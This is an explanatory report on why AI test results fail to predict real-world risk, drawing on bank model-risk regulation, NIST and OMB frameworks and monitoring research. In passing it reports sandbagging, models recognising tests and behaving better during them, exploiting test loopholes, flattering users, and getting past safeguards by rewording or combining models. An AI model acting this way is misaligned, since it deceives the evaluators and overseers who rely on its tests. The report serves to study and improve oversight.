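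Correlated errors also make some common safeguards, such as retrying, less useful. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been independent, four tries at each question would have left it without a right answer on about one question in four million. Instead, the share of questions it answered correctly at least once rose from 97.8% with one try to only 97.9% with four. Using a second model as a checker has a similar weakness, because different models tend to fail on the same questions. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant and made few mistakes on the other three questions.

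Real jobs also differ from the arithmetic because a system may notice a mistake and fix it. If it repaired two out of every three errors, the ten-step job would succeed 90% of the time. But an early mistake can make later steps harder.

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, the best systems of 2025 succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person just over two hours, but for 80% success the tasks had to be as short as 25 minutes. If the risk of failure were the same in every minute of work, 80% success should have been possible at about 40 minutes. The difference suggests that systems fail some tasks however short they are. The lengths are out of date, since they were doubling about every seven months, but a buyer who needs high reliability should still expect to give a system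 much shorter tasks than its headline figure for 50% success suggests.

### The evaluation gap

Everything so far compares one test score with another. Bengio and colleagues describe a wider problem they call the evaluation gap, which is that pre-release test results don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. They give three reasons.

Many benchmarks don't measure the ability they are supposed to measure. A model may answer a multiple-choice question correctly by using a shortcut, or because it saw the question during training. Some models have also done worse on tests than in other settings, which researchers call sandbagging. A test for dangerous abilities would then make a model look less capable than it is.

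A valid score may also fail to reflect how a model performs in use. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Something similar happened with GPT-4o, whose update also scored well.

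The other example Bengio and colleagues give is a medical study in which, they say, models with strong benchmark results gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. The original study seems to be weaker evidence than this description suggests. In *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, Bhimani, Miller and colleagues (2025) report that 5,969 nurses and 265 doctors evaluated over 307,000 calls with Polaris, a telephone agent that gives patients information, follows up on their care and handles administration. The share of correct medical advice rose from about 80% in an early version to 99.38% in Polaris 3.0. The abstract reports no benchmark scores to compare with these results.

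It is also doubtful that the calls were with real patients. Hippocratic AI, which makes Polaris, has described them in two ways. Its *Clinical Research* page refers to "real patient calls", but in its *Polaris 3.0 Safety Constellation Architecture*, the chief executive, Munjal Shah, calls them "test calls" by clinicians whom the company had hired, and counts 1.85 million patient calls separately. Shah's description is probably right, because a later company paper, *Perfecting Human–AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026), also separates clinicians' test calls from live ones. If so, the study shows how many errors a very large test can find, but gives little evidence of how a well-tested product behaves with patients.

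In the study, correct advice rose from 96.79% in Polaris 1.0 to 98.75% in Polaris 2.0, but the rate of severe-harm concerns apparently rose too, from 0.06% to 0.10%, before falling to 0.00% in version 3.0. The increase could be chance, but a company that looked only at the overall rate of correct advice would have missed it. The 0.00% is rounded, so it is compatible with almost 50 such cases in a million.

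The third reason for the gap is that people use general-purpose systems for so many things that no set of tests can anticipate every failure. Bengio and colleagues note that just rewording a harmful request can get it past a model's safeguards. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) adds that users change their behaviour in response to a system, so the cases it handles in use depend partly on the system itself. It also notes that a benchmark usually tests a single model rather than the whole configured system. This position paper doesn't measure the size of these effects, but Amsterdam's pilot and the early Epic model both did worse on new cases.

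### Models that recognise tests

According to Bengio and colleagues, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. A test is informative about real use only if the model behaves roughly the same way in both. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the company may not be able to infer from a good result how the model will behave in real use.

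In the pharmacy example, 10,000 questions without a dangerous answer put the failure rate below about 3 in 10,000, by the rule of three. But suppose the model recognises 90% of the questions as tests and always answers those carefully, whatever it does with customers. Then only the other 1,000 questions are evidence about real use, and the upper bound rises to about 3 in 1,000. If the model recognises every question as a test, the results put no upper bound on the failure rate in real use, and another million questions of the same kind wouldn't help.

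Vadlamani and colleagues mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example of a gamed test. The cars' software detected when an official emissions test was running and made the engine run cleaner during the test. Volkswagen's engineers programmed this deliberately, but a language model might learn similar behavior in training without anyone intending it.

How much it matters that a model recognises a test depends on what the test measures. A model that can't count the mugs in a picture still can't when it recognises that it is being tested, so recognition is probably a small problem for Kelly's results. It is a much bigger problem for behaviour that a model can vary, such as whether it deceives a user, obeys a restriction or shows a dangerous skill. Bengio and colleagues also caution that models that behaved differently in experiments may not do so in real deployments.

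Tests can mislead even when the model doesn't recognise them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in October 2026 that a model could call an act harmful when asked about it and still do it. Such a model could get an excellent score on a safety test made up of questions about good conduct. To find out how a model behaves, testers have to give it tasks in a setting close enough to real work that the results apply there.

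### Where tests did predict use

Some tests have predicted behaviour in use quite well. GPT-5 scored 64% lower than GPT-4o on OpenAI's offline sycophancy test, close to the drop OpenAI measured in early tests on real traffic. Epic's internal tests of the second version of its sepsis model also came close to predicting how many alerts would be right in the hospitals that Wong and colleagues later studied.

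Both companies tested a fairly narrow task and measured the same thing before release that people measured afterwards. Epic tested on hospital patients, and OpenAI tested for one fault. Predicting a change is also easier than predicting a level. OpenAI's two results agree on how much sycophancy fell, but they don't establish how often GPT-5 still flatters people.

Polaris may be another example. Mukherjee and colleagues report a clinical safety score of 99.9% over more than 10 million real patient calls, which is consistent with the 99.38% correct advice in the earlier study. This is weaker evidence because the two scores measure different things and the company produced both.

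The same paper suggests that a test can also make a product look worse than it is. Polaris combines a main language model with more than thirty supervisor models that check things like doses and lab results. The company reports a medication error rate of 3.1% for the main model alone and 0.01% for the whole system. By those figures, testing only the main model would have overestimated the product's medication error rate about 300-fold.

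## Bank supervision: validated models are still treated as risky

US bank regulators have dealt for much longer than AI companies with the risk that remains after a model passes its tests. Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, what a security is worth and how much money to hold against losses, and an error in one can cost billions. Regulators therefore advise banks to test a model before relying on it, and to keep treating it as a source of risk after it passes.

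The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on credit scoring models in 1997. The 2008 financial crisis made model risk a more urgent concern. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says that banks relied on models that underestimated how strongly losses move together in a crisis, and that too few people independently challenged those models. In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued joint guidance on model risk, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 all three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, which the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced to national banks.

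### What makes a model risky

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which contains the text of SR 26-2, defines model risk as "the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models". These consequences may come from decisions based on a model's output, so model risk includes more than the model's error rate. But the definition covers only financial consequences. If a bank wrongly refuses a customer a loan because of a model, the refusal seems to count mainly for what it costs the bank, although other laws protect the customer.

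The agencies assess a model's risk by how the bank built it and what the bank does with it:

- Inherent risk depends on the model's assumptions, its complexity, the quality of its inputs and the limits of its data. This is narrower than the usual meaning, risk before safeguards.
- Exposure is how much the output matters to the bank's decisions. A bank can measure it, for example by the size of the loan portfolio.
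- Purpose is what the model is for. A model that helps a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally counts as riskier than one that does neither.

Exposure and purpose together determine a model's materiality. Suppose two banks buy the same model for predicting loan defaults. One uses it for $50 million of boat loans and the other for $20 billion of mortgages. If defaults are one percentage point higher than predicted, the first bank has an extra $500,000 of bad loans and the second has $200 million. The model has the same inherent risk in both banks, but the second bank should check it much more thoroughly. If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may do little more than list the model and watch for changes that would make it material.

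Even an accurate model can carry high risk if a bank misuses it. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 1% of mortgages will default in an ordinary year, and the bank uses that figure to decide how much money it needs to survive a recession. The figure doesn't estimate defaults in a recession, and more tests on ordinary years would not reveal the mistake, because the model is accurate for those years. The agencies therefore advise developers to start with a clear statement of purpose, and banks to consider further analysis before they extend a model to a new use.

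Supervisors also advise banks to assess the risk of all their models together. If the models for mortgages, building loans and mortgage-backed securities all assume that house prices won't fall, one slump can make all three wrong. Validators who looked at each model separately might approve all three.

### Validation and effective challenge

A bank usually validates a model before first using it. Validation has three parts, and the third continues for as long as the model is in use.

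The first part is a review of conceptual soundness, in which validators examine the model's design, assumptions, choice of data and early tests. When a model's theory is hard to assess, they may use interpretability measures or compare the model with others. The review can find faults in a model that scores well. For example, someone who read the inputs to Epic's first sepsis model could have asked why they included antibiotics.

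Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what happened. If a model gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 2% chance of defaulting within a year, about 20 should default. If 35 do, the model probably underestimates the risk, unless something like a factory closure hit many of them at once. In lending, outcomes analysis can't cover rejected applicants, because the bank never learns whether they would have repaid. Amsterdam had a similar problem with Smart Check's training data.

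Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change. When performance slips, the bank can apply an overlay, which is an adjustment that staff make to the model's output, such as adding one percentage point to every predicted default rate after a rise in unemployment. It can also recalibrate the model by re-estimating its parameters from recent data, or redevelop it with a new design. An overlay is quick, but adding a point to every prediction doesn't change how the model ranks borrowers, so the AUROC stays the same. If the model has started to rate risky borrowers as safe, the bank probably needs to redevelop it.

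All of this depends on what the agencies call effective challenge, which is critical analysis by experts who understand the model, are independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. OpenAI's testers knew enough to doubt the GPT-4o update but lacked the influence to stop it.

The same principles apply to models that a bank buys, although the vendor may keep the code, data or method secret. The agencies advise banks to learn what they can about a vendor's model, have their own staff or outsiders validate it, and compare its outputs with real outcomes. Hospitals did much the same when they tested Epic's model on their own patients.

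The agencies write that even when a bank validates a model rigorously, "material model risk can remain". They recommend that people who use a model's output understand and communicate the model's limitations, monitor its performance, periodically review whether it is still relevant and use other analysis alongside it. They also advise banks to make clear who is responsible for each key activity. But they do not set out a separate step in which a named person accepts the remaining risk, so a bank could follow all this advice without anyone having to decide that the risk was tolerable.

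### JPMorgan's trading loss in 2012

In 2012 JPMorgan lost billions of dollars on trades by its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare cash. The office had just adopted a new risk model that understated how much it could lose. *How JPMorgan lost over $4B* (2013), a post on an investment blog, quotes at length from the bank's own task force report on the failure, dated January 2013.

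The model estimated value at risk, or VaR, a standard measure of how much a portfolio could lose over a short period. If a portfolio has a one-day VaR of $100 million at the 95% level, its losses should exceed $100 million on about one trading day in 20. Banks use VaR to limit how much traders may risk, so an underestimate can let a trader take larger positions.

The developer of the new model reported to a trader, and the employee who later ran it each day reported to the developer. While the bank's Model Review Group was assessing the model in January 2012, staff from the office's risk team regularly contacted the group about its progress. The trader told the developer to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". The task force found some evidence that the group sped up its review as a result, and that it may have been more willing to overlook operational flaws that were already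 apparent.

The model went into use in February. One of its spreadsheets contained an error in the calculation of changes in hazard rates, which measure how likely a borrower is to default. For an old rate $h_0$ and a new rate $h_1$, the developer meant to divide the change by the average of the two rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum:

$$\text{intended: } \frac{h_1-h_0}{(h_1+h_0)/2} \qquad \text{actual: } \frac{h_1-h_0}{h_1+h_0}$$

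If a rate rose from 2% to 3%, the spreadsheet calculated a change of 20% instead of the intended 40%. The error always halved the change, so the market looked half as volatile as it was. The task force thought this probably lowered the VaR but could not determine by how much, because the error might not have affected every instrument and changes in correlation would have offset part of the reduction. Some holdings also traded so rarely that the model used the same price for several days in a row, which made them look more stable than they were.

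Outcomes analysis might have exposed an error of this size fairly quickly. Suppose the VaR was half what it should have been and daily results followed a normal distribution. Losses would then exceed the 95% VaR about four times in a month of trading instead of once. Outcomes analysis would have worked less well for the rarely traded holdings, because unchanged prices also hide daily losses.

Staff had a warning on 10 April, when a different spreadsheet error left a $400 million loss out of that day's VaR. They noticed and corrected it promptly, but treated it as a one-off and didn't look for other errors. The Chief Investment Office's trading losses for the second quarter were $4.4 billion before tax.

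Traders chose the positions, so that whole loss can't be attributed to one formula. But the case shows how a review can approve a model without providing effective challenge, even though SR 11-7 had been in place for nine months. The developer worked for someone whose risks the model measured, and the reviewers were under pressure from people who wanted it approved.

SR 26-2 addresses this kind of pressure by advising banks to watch for conflicts of interest between the people who build models and those who validate them. It also allows for cases where a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete. The bank should then tell users about the model's limitations and consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. That seems safer than rushing the approval, because people may treat a hastily approved model as if it had passed a full review.

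### What the agencies loosened

SR 26-2 keeps most of the ideas of the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, but puts less pressure on banks to follow them. The agencies write that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", though they can still act if poor management of model risk leads a bank to break the law or operate in an unsafe or unsound way. SR 11-7 was also formally guidance, but according to the law firm Davis Polk, examiners had long treated it as if it had the force of law. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, had concluded that it was legally a rule.

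The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank with many complex models may also need it. Their definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic, such as ordinary spreadsheet calculations. JPMorgan's VaR model would still count because it applied statistical theory, but the same error in a simpler spreadsheet might fall outside the guidance.

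The agencies justify the changes by citing their supervisory experience, feedback from banks and advances in modelling. In a news release, the OCC (2026) said the changes were also meant to reduce "unnecessary burden". Davis Polk reports a widespread view that the old guidance was too prescriptive yet unclear in important places. Another opinion article, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that SR 11-7 addressed only the risk of using bad models, whereas SR 26-2 also recognises the risk of not using models. This is a fair point, because a bank without a model relies on its staff's judgement, and staff can be biased, as Amsterdam's caseworkers were.

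Critics worry that examiners now have too little power to intervene. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, because these could obstruct oversight of risks from AI. The stricter guidance did not prevent JPMorgan's failure, so strict wording is not enough. But a validator can more easily resist an impatient trader if an examiner might criticise the bank for ignoring the validator's objection, and SR 26-2 weakens that threat.

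### Generative AI

SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI, such as machine-learning models that score loan applications. Banks should use their own risk management to choose suitable controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover.

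The critical article in American Banker accepts that the old framework didn't suit language models, but objects that the agencies removed it without a replacement. Its main concern is networks of agents, in which each agent's output becomes the next one's input, so a mistake can spread through a whole business process. SR 26-2's advice to look at dependencies between models would be a sensible starting point for such networks, even though the guidance doesn't apply to them.

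In April the agencies promised to ask the public "in the near future" for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The request was still a plan on 9 July, when the consulting firm CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that examiners had already begun to ask about AI in routine examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, lists of documents and risk tiers for examiners.

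On 4 November, the OCC (2026) took the most substantial federal step by issuing a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI, mainly generative and agentic systems. Its title, *Super Intelligence*, uses an executive order's term for artificial intelligence. The OCC suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure or misuse grow, even if the technology is simple. In its example, a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts.

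According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, some principles of model risk management may still help with these systems. Banks may need to adapt those principles because the same input can produce different outputs and a vendor may keep updating the model. The framework also suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

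This partly fills the gap critics complained about, but only for banks the OCC supervises, and the framework creates no new expectations or enforceable standards for them. A bank can use it to learn what an examiner may ask, but it doesn't specify which answers would be good enough.

Four federal regulators have proposed new guidance on managing outside suppliers, which may also affect banks that buy AI from vendors. It would replace the regulators' existing guidance and would be non-binding too. Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that the public can comment until 16 December 2026.

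## US government frameworks: NIST and the rules for federal agencies

The US government's general guidance on AI risk is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. It is voluntary, like the bank regulators' guidance, but any organisation can use it for any kind of AI, including the generative systems the bank regulators left out. Federal agencies must follow a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees them. For an agency's riskiest systems, OMB requires someone to accept the risk and sign for it.

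### The medicines assistant under NIST's framework

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers responsibilities and policies, map covers where a system will be used and what could go wrong there, measure covers testing and tracking, and manage covers what to do about the risks. Each function breaks down into outcomes, such as MEASURE 2.6, and organisations can choose which ones to pursue. NIST is currently revising the framework.

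Suppose the firm that makes the medicines assistant follows the NIST framework. Under MAP 1.5, the firm decides how much risk it will tolerate and writes this down, for example at most one customer a day falling ill because of a dangerous answer. MEASURE 2.6 then calls for the firm to demonstrate that the assistant is safe, that "its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance", and that it can fail safely, particularly when questions go beyond its knowledge limits.

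With a pharmacist at the counter, one dangerous answer in a hundred makes somebody ill, so the firm can tolerate 100 dangerous answers in a day's million questions. The firm found no failures in 10,000 test questions, but there could still be up to 300 dangerous answers a day. To show that the risk is within its tolerance, it would need about 30,000 test questions without a failure, or about 150,000 if the chain had no pharmacists.

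The firm could also meet MEASURE 2.6 by raising its tolerance to three sick customers a day. NIST sets no tolerance, and its wording doesn't stop a firm from choosing one after seeing the results. Srivastava would prevent this by counting a claim about a failure rate as supported only if the firm fixed the threshold before the test.

MANAGE 1.3 covers how to respond to high-priority risks. Options include mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting them. The firm might mitigate the risk from misspelt brand names by having the assistant confirm which drug the customer means. It might avoid the risk from children's doses by blocking such questions, transfer some of the cost of lawsuits to an insurer, and accept the rest.

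Under MANAGE 1.4, the firm documents the residual risks "to both downstream acquirers of AI systems and end users", who here are the pharmacy chain and its customers. NIST's companion playbook suggests disclosing these risks, known limitations and requirements for safe operation to the organisations that buy or use the system. The chain would then learn that the firm's safety estimate assumes a pharmacist at every counter, which it ought to know before cutting staff.

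Under MANAGE 2.4, the firm needs working mechanisms to bypass or deactivate a system that shows "performance or outcomes inconsistent with intended use", and people who know that doing so is their job. The playbook adds other reasons to deactivate a system, such as a risk that exceeds the tolerance or one that nobody can mitigate in time. It also recommends backup systems and criteria for switching the product on again. For the assistant, this could mean that a named manager can take it offline on a Sunday night and send customers to a telephone line staffed by pharmacists.

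MANAGE 4.1 calls for the firm to carry out a monitoring plan after release that includes ways to collect users' reports, override the system, respond to incidents and manage changes. The playbook suggests repeating tests of accuracy and fairness on the live system and sharing information about errors and near misses with other organisations.

### What the framework leaves open

A firm that did all this would know much more about its product than one that looked only at test scores. MEASURE 1.1 alone might have helped OpenAI with GPT-4o, because it calls for organisations to document the risks they will not or cannot measure, which would have included sycophancy.

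But MANAGE 1.4 calls only for documentation. The firm could record that it ran too few tests for dangerous answers to people writing in a second language, and launch the next day. NIST also calls for an overall decision on whether deployment should proceed (MANAGE 1.1) and for executives to take responsibility for decisions about risk (GOVERN 2.3), but neither requires anyone to explain why a particular residual risk is tolerable. A good executive would presumably ask for an explanation, but the firm's paperwork would look just as complete without one.

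The wording of MANAGE 1.4 also leaves out people who neither buy nor use the AI system. In Amsterdam, the end users of Smart Check were city staff, but a mistaken flag could hurt welfare applicants. Other outcomes in the framework cover effects on individuals and communities, so an organisation that used the whole framework would consider the applicants, but one that used only the outcome on residual risk might not.

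NIST does not set a risk tolerance because the same framework has to serve a hospital and a film recommendation service, and no single tolerance would suit both. But this means an organisation can follow the framework and still accept a risk that most people would reject.

### The binding rules for federal agencies

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, replaced a Biden administration memorandum and kept many of its safeguards. It excludes national security systems, and intelligence agencies don't have to follow its risk management rules.

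The strictest rules apply to high-impact AI. A use is high-impact if the system's output is a "principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, civil rights, access to government services, health or critical infrastructure. OMB also presumes that 15 categories of use are high-impact, including diagnosing patients or assessing their risks, and detecting fraud against government services. The presumption would cover a federal hospital's use of Epic's sepsis model and a federal benefits office's use of Smart Check. An official can rebut it in writing.

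Before deploying a high-impact system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. If the vendor keeps the model secret, the agency can query the system and examine its answers, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results. The agency must also complete an impact assessment, which covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its possible effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review the assessment. The reviewer's comments go to the person who will accept the risk, who must sign.

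This improves on MANAGE 1.4 because a person who has seen the objections must sign the decision. But OMB doesn't say how much risk is too much, so the signature shows who accepted the risk but not whether it was acceptable. OMB also wants the decision made at the lowest appropriate level, preferably by an official who is accountable for the programme's success. Such an official will understand what the system is for, but may be under pressure to launch it, as the staff behind JPMorgan's risk model were.

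After deployment, agencies must test the system and have people review it periodically to look for harm, but only "where feasible". They must also train operators, provide human oversight, give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate, and collect feedback from users and the public.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of these requirements for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) also makes waivers part of agencies' annual reporting.

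The other route is a pilot, which is exempt if it is small and short, the chief AI officer approves it, people can opt in and out when possible, and the agency applies the safeguards where practicable. A US agency could probably have run Amsterdam's three-month pilot under this exemption, even though the model's flags led to real investigations.

Agencies had 365 days to document that their high-impact systems met the requirements. After 3 April 2026, they had to safely stop using any system that did not meet them.

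### What agencies had done by the deadline

Federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that OMB's combined inventory for 2025 lists about 3,600 uses, 12% of them high-impact. Government Executive (2026) reports that 215 of the 445 high-impact uses are at the Department of Veterans Affairs, including one that summarises clinical data.

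Agencies seem to have applied the definition of high-impact AI very differently. FedScoop found that high-impact uses made up 59% of the Veterans Affairs inventory, while the Department of Health and Human Services, which has the largest inventory, reported only two. Agencies also listed 110 uses that fell into categories presumed to be high-impact but that officials had decided were not. Valerie Wirtschafter, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told FedScoop that many agencies justified this by saying the AI was not the principal basis for a decision, a test she considers extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, would rather ask whether the system is part of the decision at all, which is easier to establish.

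Friedler's test would cover many harmless uses, such as a tool that sorts a caseworker's email. But the current test is weak where AI most often affects people, because an agency can nearly always point to an employee who makes the final decision. OMB says a system can be high-impact with or without human oversight, but if Veterans Affairs put the medicines assistant in its pharmacies, an official could still argue that the pharmacist's judgement was the principal basis for each sale.

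The safeguards were far from complete. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* sorted agencies' answers for the 445 high-impact systems. Agencies had established ongoing monitoring for 40 systems, were setting it up for 87, and had stated nothing about the other 318. The counts for testing, impact assessments and independent review were similar. These figures make compliance look worse than it was, because many of the systems were not yet in use and so didn't need all the safeguards. The tally may also miss updates that agencies made around the deadline.

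For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies about the deadline. Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance details for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, and had retired four others or moved them back to development. The Department of Labor said it had paused or stopped every use that did not meet the requirements. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete and the monitoring was still in development.

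Other agencies exempted systems from the requirements by reclassifying them as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this with two Microsoft Copilot tools, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records management system. These changes may well be correct, since general office software is an odd fit for the high-impact category. Still, an agency that reclassifies a system just as the rules take effect should explain why.

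The Departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had neither answered FedScoop nor posted updated inventories. Homeland Security's systems include Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to photograph people and search a database for a match. Before the deadline, MeriTalk reported that none of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a completed impact assessment. Long government shutdowns had disrupted some of this work, but agencies had been preparing for similar rules since March 2024.

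Hardly any agency used a waiver. The one that FedScoop describes, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, removed the independent review for a document search tool that the Department of Energy didn't classify as high-impact. Given the gaps in the inventories, some agencies may have missed the deadline without asking for a waiver, so the small number of waivers doesn't necessarily mean that agencies met the requirements.

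All of this comes from agencies' own entries and statements. The compliance entries show whether an agency reports having a safeguard, but not how well the safeguard works or how much risk remains. Even with a complete inventory, an outsider could not tell how much risk the officials who signed had accepted.

### How much monitoring can do

Both NIST and OMB rely on monitoring to catch what tests miss. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, looked at how ready organisations are to do it. The work, published by NIST in March as AI 800-4, draws on 87 papers and three workshops, attended by about 200 outside experts and by specialists from more than ten federal agencies. The researchers sorted monitoring into six categories:

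- Functionality: whether the system still works as intended.
- Operations: whether the service runs consistently across its infrastructure.
- Human factors: how people use the system, and whether it is transparent to them.
- Security: whether the system is open to attack or misuse.
- Compliance: whether it follows laws, standards and policies.
- Large-scale impacts: whether it benefits or harms people more widely.

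The most basic obstacle is the lack of ground truth, a reliable record of which outputs were right. Hospitals can check Epic's alerts against what happened to the patients. The pharmacy firm has no such record, because a customer who falls ill may never connect the illness with a chatbot. Experts could label a sample of the answers, but this takes time and money. The firm could also ask customers, but a workshop participant warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys or answer only when they are unhappy.

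Missing ground truth also makes it harder to detect drift, a gradual change in inputs or performance. The firm can see that customers have started to ask about a new drug by comparing their questions with the test questions, but it needs labels to find out whether the answers have got worse. It also needs a baseline for normal performance and a threshold for action, and participants reported that organisations often lack both.

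Different organizations usually hold the relevant records. The firm has the conversations, the pharmacy chain has the sales data, and hospitals have the diagnoses. Combining them might reveal which answers made people ill, but it would also create a file on each customer's medicines and illnesses. Rao and colleagues note that the law limits sharing personal data without consent, and that privacy promises to business customers can also block sharing.

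Weak incentives make these problems worse. Participants mentioned pressure to move fast, a lack of reasons to report incidents, and customers who don't want to pay for monitoring. Cost matters most where people have to check the outputs or an AI agent carries out long tasks that are expensive to review. Some models may also behave differently when they detect monitoring, so monitoring can have the same weakness as testing.

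Rao and colleagues collected and sorted experts' opinions. They didn't measure how often each obstacle causes monitoring to fail, so their work can't show how much risk remains despite monitoring. A calculation for the medicines assistant gives some idea of that risk.

Suppose the firm's test questions missed a fault with misspelt brand names that affects one real question in a thousand. If pharmacists check 1,000 of each day's million conversations, chosen at random, and recognise every dangerous answer they read, they have a 95% chance of finding the fault within three days. More test questions of the same kind would not have found it, so monitoring is better than more testing here.

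In those three days, however, customers would receive about 3,000 dangerous answers. If the fault were ten times rarer, the pharmacists would need about 30 days to find it with the same confidence, and customers would still receive about 3,000 dangerous answers in that time. When reviewers check one conversation in a thousand, about a thousand dangerous answers get through on average before they see the first, however rare the fault is. If one in a hundred of those answers makes somebody ill, an average of about ten customers get sick before reviewers see the fault.

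Random checks protect later customers, by showing the firm what to fix. To protect the customer who gets the dangerous answer, the firm would have to act within minutes. Srivastava divides this task into three probabilities: $d$, that the monitoring detects a failure; $t$, that somebody then intervenes in time; and $c$, that the intervention contains the failure. The share of harm that remains is

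$$1 - d \times t \times c.$$

Suppose an automatic monitor recognises 80% of dangerous answers, its warning reaches the pharmacist before the customer leaves in half of those cases, and the pharmacist persuades 90% of those customers not to take the combination. Together these steps prevent $0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.36$, or 36%, of the harm. The other 64% remains, although the vendor could truthfully advertise that its monitor detects 80% of dangerous answers. This calculation assumes that the answers the monitor misses are no more harmful than the ones it catches. If the monitor mostly catches blatant mistakes that customers would have doubted anyway, more than 64% of the harm remains.

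Monitoring therefore reduces residual risk, sometimes by a lot, but it can't justify releasing a product with a severe and irreversible fault. It works best for harm that is easy to reverse and as obvious as GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025.

### Evidence that expires

Two proposals from 2026 would treat a good test result as something that goes out of date. Srivastava's starts from the list of components behind each piece of evidence. When one of them changes, the effect on the evidence depends on how large the change is and how much the evidence relied on that component. Srivastava offers these defaults:

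| How much the evidence depends on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| To a relevant degree | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripherally | No effect | No effect | Review |

If the pharmacy firm replaced its language model, its 10,000 clean answers would become invalid because they depended critically on the old one. A separate study of how often pharmacists catch dangerous answers might depend on the model only peripherally, so the firm would just check that it still applied. The firm would avoid the expense of repeating every test after every update, without relying on outdated results. Permission to operate also can't extend past the expiry date of the evidence it depends on.

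Srivastava works through an example of an invented customer service agent that can issue refunds. In 60 forced attempts, no refund above the limit went through, which puts the failure rate below about 6%. This is enough only for a pilot on 5% of support tickets for 30 days. A major change to the model would invalidate that result and require a new review of the permission. The example shows that the rules can produce a definite answer, but not that they would prevent harm in a real company.

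The proposal depends on someone listing the components correctly and judging the size of each change. GPT-4o shows how this could go wrong, since OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. Srivastava acknowledges that the rules don't handle the build-up of small changes, and suggests organisations set their own limit. A deployer may also not know that its provider has changed the model. Srivastava doesn't know how much work the records would take, and they might be a heavy burden for a firm that releases weekly updates.

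### Uncertainty with an owner

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) address a harder case, AI agents that help commanders direct forces. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that these rely on eight assumptions, all of which agents weaken. One is that the system stays the same after the test. An agent that remembers earlier missions can behave differently from one week to the next even if nobody has updated anything, so a rule triggered only by declared changes would miss the change in behavior.

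Evidence about the separate parts of an AI system may not apply to the whole system. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe results 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone.

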